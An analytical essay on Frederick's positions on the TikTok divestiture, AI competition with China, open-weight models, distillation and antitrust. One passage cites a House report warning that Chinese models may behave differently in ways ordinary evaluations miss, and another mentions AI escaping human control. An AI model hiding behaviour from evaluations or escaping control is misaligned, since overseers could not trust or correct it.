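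The venture is responsible for moderating content and protecting American users' data, which Oracle stores. It licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), and is retraining it on American data. Retraining would probably weaken a bias the algorithm learned from earlier data, but not one written into the code by hand, so the venture's code reviews matter as well.

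The Office of Legal Counsel took its main facts about the venture's independence from a letter by the venture's general counsel. Those facts are company assurances, much like the ones Frederick refused to accept from TikTok in 2023.

The office was considering whether federal employees could use the app on government devices, which Congress had barred in 2022. That ban covers software from any entity "owned by ByteDance", and the lawyers concluded that "owned" requires a controlling stake. They acknowledged the counterargument that Congress had put no exception for divestiture in the device ban and may have wanted a stricter rule there. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the conclusion as a redefinition of the word. In August the White House budget director lifted the device ban, telling agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) that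 "TikTok may be used on government devices".

The algorithm license makes it hard to tell whether the deal meets the 2024 law. If ByteDance handed over a copy of the software and had no further involvement, the venture could fairly claim to operate it alone. If ByteDance engineers keep supplying updates, that looks like the cooperation the law forbids. The law leaves the decision to the president, and Trump decided that the deal qualifies.

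Investors in TikTok's competitors are challenging that decision in a federal appeals court. In March 2026 they asked to add an anonymous former TikTok employee to the case. Their filing, *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), alleges that ByteDance and TikTok still have a "deep" operational relationship and that ByteDance can still take Americans' data and promote propaganda to them. These are allegations from investors with a financial interest in the outcome, but a former employee could have direct knowledge of how the two companies work together. The government said it would ask the court to dismiss the case.

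The deal can only be compared with what Frederick wrote before it. One of her main concerns was that Beijing could give orders to TikTok's owner. The deal reduces that risk considerably if its terms hold, because a minority shareholder can't order the venture to hand over data, and the venture can fight demands in American courts.

The deal does less about the algorithm. In 2023 she dismissed TikTok's earlier security plan, Project Texas, partly because ByteDance intended to keep the source code. Fortune (2026) notes that the venture closely resembles ByteDance's own earlier proposal, with Oracle hosting the data and outsiders reviewing the code. The main difference is that ByteDance no longer has a controlling stake. Under her framework, officials would still have to ask who can change the algorithm and who would detect a change.

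ByteDance also still earns money from American users. In September 2025 Reuters reported, in a passage reprinted by Hiru News, that ByteDance would keep TikTok's American business operations but give up control of data, content and the algorithm. If those operations include advertising, they will need some information about what users watch or buy. Frederick wanted a law to stop TikTok or any other app from sending such data to ByteDance.

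## How does she think America should compete with China on AI?

Frederick wants the United States to set the rules for AI without China's cooperation, and to win foreign customers by protecting their privacy and being open about how its products work. She also wants antitrust laws that help smaller American companies challenge the largest ones. Openness is the awkward part of this plan because Chinese companies can download anything American companies release. Chinese companies have since released their own models openly, and American businesses now build on them.

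### The case against working with China

In 2023 President Biden promised to work with "our competitors" to harness AI "for good". Frederick and Jake Denton, then a research associate at Heritage, answered in *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI* (2023) that this would only help the CCP write the rules for the technology.

They start with repression inside China. In Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other minorities, a state data system uses AI to flag whole categories of people for detention. The company iFlytek was working with the government on software to recognize individual voices in phone calls. A surveillance project called Sharp Eyes analyzed people's movements, associations, medical records and online behavior.

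They also argue that joint work would strengthen China's armed forces. They cite a 2020 Pentagon report on uncrewed patrol vessels for the South China Sea and on armed drone swarms that supposedly find and attack targets by themselves. The Chinese military also planned to use AI to find weak points in American systems and strike them.

Their evidence that American companies contribute to this is thinner. They quote General Joseph Dunford, then the top U.S. military officer, who said in 2019 that the work of companies like Google in China was "a direct benefit" to the Chinese military. In an earlier paper, Frederick quoted him as saying that Google's research there "indirectly benefits" that military. Neither quotation identifies a weapon that the research improved.

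All this is good evidence that the two governments want different things from AI, but it doesn't rule out every kind of cooperation. Some safety agreements require no exchange of technology, such as the one Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joint research is harder to separate from capabilities, since a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably might do the same for a drone. Frederick and Denton therefore have a strong case against joint AI development with China, but a weak one against measures like a hotline for accidents.

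Staying out of AI talks also has drawbacks. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that Beijing gains diplomatically from the talks even if its own participation is mostly for show, so Washington should help shape international rules. The Human Rights Foundation's *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) is closer to Frederick's position. It urges caution about any U.S.-China cooperation and warns against ignoring the CCP's censorship and surveillance for the sake of AI guardrails, but doesn't reject talks altogether.

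### 296 surveillance relationships

Frederick and Denton write that China "maintains 296 surveillance relationships in 96 countries". The figure almost certainly comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that maps the foreign business of Chinese technology companies. In November 2019 its map listed 295 such relationships in 96 countries, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Cave, Ryan and Xu write in *Mapping more of China's tech giants* that this update added iFlytek, Yitu and CloudWalk, all of which Frederick and Denton mention.

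If so, the number they introduced with the word "today" was nearly four years old. By then ASPI had relaunched the map with four more companies and new data, according to its *Mapping China's Tech Giants* (2021), so a current count would probably have been different.

Their wording also makes the relationships sound more official than they may be. ASPI counted the foreign activities of 23 companies and organizations, so many of the relationships are presumably sales to foreign police forces or cities. The Chinese state is still involved in some, because its export-import bank often lends buyers the money.

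Other counts from the same period differ widely. Greitens (2020) lists a Freedom House report covering 18 countries, an earlier ASPI report covering 43 and a report from another think tank covering 52. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, claimed customers for its "safe city" systems in more than 100 countries and regions, but it had a commercial reason to exaggerate. There is no agreed definition of a surveillance export, so 96 is a rough indication of scale.

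Later evidence supports the broad claim more strongly than it supports the number. China is the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology, according to ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025).

Frederick and Denton are less convincing when they write that the CCP exports these tools to "like-minded governments". Brookings' *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, a summary of Greitens's research, reports little correlation between how democratic a country is and whether it adopts Chinese surveillance technology. Countries with high crime rates or strategic importance to China are more likely to buy it. Researchers didn't yet know whether the technology weakens democracy in the places that install it. In *PRC Export of Surveillance and Security Technologies* (2024), the International Republican Institute, an American group that promotes democracy, found no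 apparent unified Chinese strategy to export repression.

### Standards, open models and explainable AI

The institute found that China and its partners were trying to shape international technical standards, and Frederick and Denton want the United States to push back. Standards bodies agree on specifications, such as what a facial recognition system records about each face. Manufacturers follow these specifications so that their products work together and buyers will accept them. Frederick and Denton say Chinese facial recognition standards sort people by eyebrow size and skin color. If an international standard included those categories, companies everywhere would have a reason to build them into their products.

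This proposal is sensible, but it doesn't specify a body or a standard to start with. It would also mean negotiating with Chinese delegates, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to work with China.

They also want Congress to promote explainable AI, meaning methods that show how a system reached its output. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, for example, such a method might reveal that the applicant's address counted for more than her income. She could then challenge the decision. Such explanations are much harder to produce for large language models, which have billions of parameters, and researchers can still explain only part of what those models do.

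Frederick and Denton fear that without explainable AI there could be more systems like the Chinese algorithms that secretly sort people by ethnicity. But a government that wants to sort people this way doesn't need an explanation of its own software. Explanations help when courts, reporters or customers can act on them. Frederick claims American companies have this same advantage over TikTok.

Their remaining proposal is for American companies to open-source "elements" of their AI so that outsiders can find and fix potential malicious uses. They praise OpenAI for releasing a smaller version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI released the small version first because it worried about misuse of the full one, so the example is less clear than they suggest. They also hoped that early release would establish American technology as superior before China "ships and standardizes its own offerings".

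Frederick developed the commercial side of this idea in an interview, apparently from 2024, that Blaze Media's *Can we win the tech cold war with China?* summarizes. She argued that America's "strategic advantage" would come from building American values into its technology. If the United States and its allies solved the privacy problem, she said, they could dictate the design of products that the rest of the world wants.

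There is little evidence so far that privacy wins customers in this way. Greitens found that leaders who adopt Chinese surveillance systems have some concerns about data security and civil liberties, but many focus on urgent problems such as violent crime. A police chief who wants to track suspects across a city may see strong privacy protections as a defect. Openness has been a commercial advantage mainly for China.

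### Chinese companies took the open route

The best open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. A fully open-source model also includes its code and training data, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Frederick and Denton didn't specify which of these parts American companies should release.

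In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned American companies against building on Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The chairmen compared the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well, and later found slow and expensive to remove.

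Their report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), attributes the models' popularity to low cost, customization and near-frontier performance. It concludes that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price the market demands. Its first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Three years earlier, Frederick and Denton had seen the competitive value of open release, though nothing suggests that Congress got the idea from them.

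Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wants foreign customers to build on American models because this lets the United States "set standards, norms, and dependencies", according to a July 2026 letter from his office. Frederick and Denton's plan would also create dependencies, though they wrote about values and didn't mention dependencies.

Frederick's argument about TikTok applies only partly to these models. ByteDance could change TikTok's feed at any time, and its staff could access users' data. A company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own servers, where the Chinese developer can neither see the data nor alter the copy. The remaining danger is in the model itself. The House report warns that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Better methods for explaining a model's behavior would help detect these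 differences, which is a stronger case for explainable AI than the one Frederick and Denton gave.

Open release helps rivals because Chinese laboratories and the Chinese military could study an American open-weight model, adapt it and use it in their own products. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use such a model however they like, including for cyberattacks. Frederick and Denton considered the outsiders who would report a model's flaws, but not those who would exploit them. Their plan could therefore give China more useful technology than many of the safety talks they opposed.

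Keeping models closed offers only limited protection, however. Competitors can copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. In July 2026 the White House science director said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform to distill American models on a large scale, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). The two chairmen later concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. If they are right, an American company that releases a model somewhat weaker than its best would give away less than it seems.

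China may not keep its AI models open either. Webster points out that Xi called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July 2026 speech. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese government proposed new export controls in October, making foreign users worry that it would cut them off. In *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (2026), Fedasiuk expects China's most powerful models to stop being free to download. Existing copies would keep working, but companies that rely on them would need another source of improvements. That would give American developers the opportunity Frederick wanted in 2023, if they had competitive open models to offer.

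### Would antitrust action help China?

In 2022 Congress was considering two bills aimed at the largest technology companies. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped them from favoring their own products on their platforms, and the Open App Markets Act would have forced Apple and Google to accept rival app stores. Dozens of former national security officials warned that antitrust reform would weaken the United States against China. Ellis and Frederick (2022) rejected this warning in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*.

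Frederick and Michael Ellis, a visiting fellow at Heritage, deny that Google, Apple and Amazon are "national champions", companies that advance their government's aims in return for its support. They think Alibaba and Huawei fit that description because the CCP directs their business and gives them subsidies and cheap capital. Washington has no comparable control over American companies. In 2018, for example, Google refused to continue its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program.

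Ellis and Frederick add that these companies depend on China. Apple assembled nearly all its iPhones, iPads and Macs there and earned almost a fifth of its revenue from Chinese customers. In 2017 it agreed to move Chinese users' iCloud data, along with the encryption keys, to servers in China, where a state-owned company legally owns the data. At the end of 2020, 10 percent of the AI research labs run by Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were in China.

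The evidence for these ties varies. The iCloud details come from a New York Times investigation. But Ellis and Frederick's sources for the claim that Google's Beijing lab had links to the Chinese military are The Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely opposed to the CCP, and a Daily Mail article about the investor Peter Thiel's attack on Google. They also object to KubeRay, an AI project that Microsoft shared with ByteDance, although it was open-source software. A year later, Frederick wanted American companies to open-source more of their AI.

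Haver reports in *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* that Chinese police and security agencies regularly acquire and use American technology, which is firmer support for the general concern.

Their economic argument is that a monopolist has less reason to innovate because a new product would partly replace its existing sales. They take this from the economist Kenneth Arrow and illustrate it with AT&T, which suppressed an early answering machine for more than 20 years because it feared people would make fewer calls. They expect useful defense technology to come from newer companies such as Anduril and Shield AI.

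William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes the opposing case in CSIS's *The Wrath of Khan*. He accepts that new companies may eventually innovate more than old ones, but thinks it is too risky for the United States to wait while China takes market share. American companies gained when regulators broke up AT&T. He argues that a breakup today would help Chinese companies more than small American ones, because "hurting Apple helps Huawei". He also doubts that the large technology companies are stagnant, since they lead the world in many fields.

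Reinsch's argument is strongest against breaking up companies or seriously weakening them, and neither 2022 bill would have broken up a company. The first bill also excluded companies under Chinese government control from its protections. Apple would have lost a commission when an iPhone owner bought an app from a rival American store, but that loss would not obviously have helped Huawei.

AI development since then partly supports both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic, two newer companies, overtook most of the established giants, as Ellis and Frederick might have predicted. But both companies relied on investment and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which supports Reinsch's view that large companies are valuable.

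Advocates on both sides had a stake in the outcome. Ellis and Frederick cite a Politico report that all 12 former officials who signed a 2021 letter against the bills had ties to large technology companies. Ellis himself, as the paper discloses, was general counsel of Rumble, a video company in an antitrust lawsuit against Google. But their view had wider support. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed the TikTok ban, also called the national security argument against the bills spurious, pointing out that AT&T had persuaded the Defense Department to defend its monopoly on the same grounds about 40 years earlier.

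### Does talk of a race weaken oversight?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that companies use the idea of an AI race with China to resist regulation at home. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2022 a vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal privacy bill could hurt American companies in the AI race. The institute adds that China has tightened antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, so the U.S. would not be matching China's approach by holding back from regulating its own companies.

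Little of this applies to Frederick directly. She also attacked the officials' letter that the institute criticizes, and in 2024 she asked Congress for a privacy law that individuals could enforce in court. She believed competition and privacy would make the United States stronger against China.

Still, she and Denton wrote that "China wants to win an AI race" and quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. People who oppose regulation can use the same language. In May 2026 Axios reported that leading AI companies and the Trump administration wanted a single federal AI standard. It described the patchwork of state laws as something companies had to navigate in the race with China. Frederick works for that administration but has taken no known public position on a single federal standard.

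Her own proposals for overseeing AI companies are also mild. In the 2023 article, companies "can commit" to openness and Congress should "promote" explainable AI, but no company would have to do anything. She and Denton don't explain what should happen if a safety rule slowed American developers down, which would force someone who wants both strict oversight and victory over China to choose between them.

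In that article, they discuss dangers that governments or other people create by using AI: surveillance, ethnic discrimination, propaganda, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The 2022 paper adds the market power of large companies. Neither covers AI escaping human control, serious accidents with advanced systems, or AI helping people make biological weapons. The article is a short opinion piece, and she discussed automation in the Blaze interview, so she may have considered other risks elsewhere.

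The omission matters most for her rejection of cooperation. Beijing has little reason to help the United States counter Chinese surveillance or drones. But China would also be in danger if one of its laboratories lost control of a powerful system, or if a terrorist used an open-weight model to design a virus. Its government would then have a selfish reason to keep a safety agreement, and Frederick and Denton's case against cooperation doesn't address that possibility.
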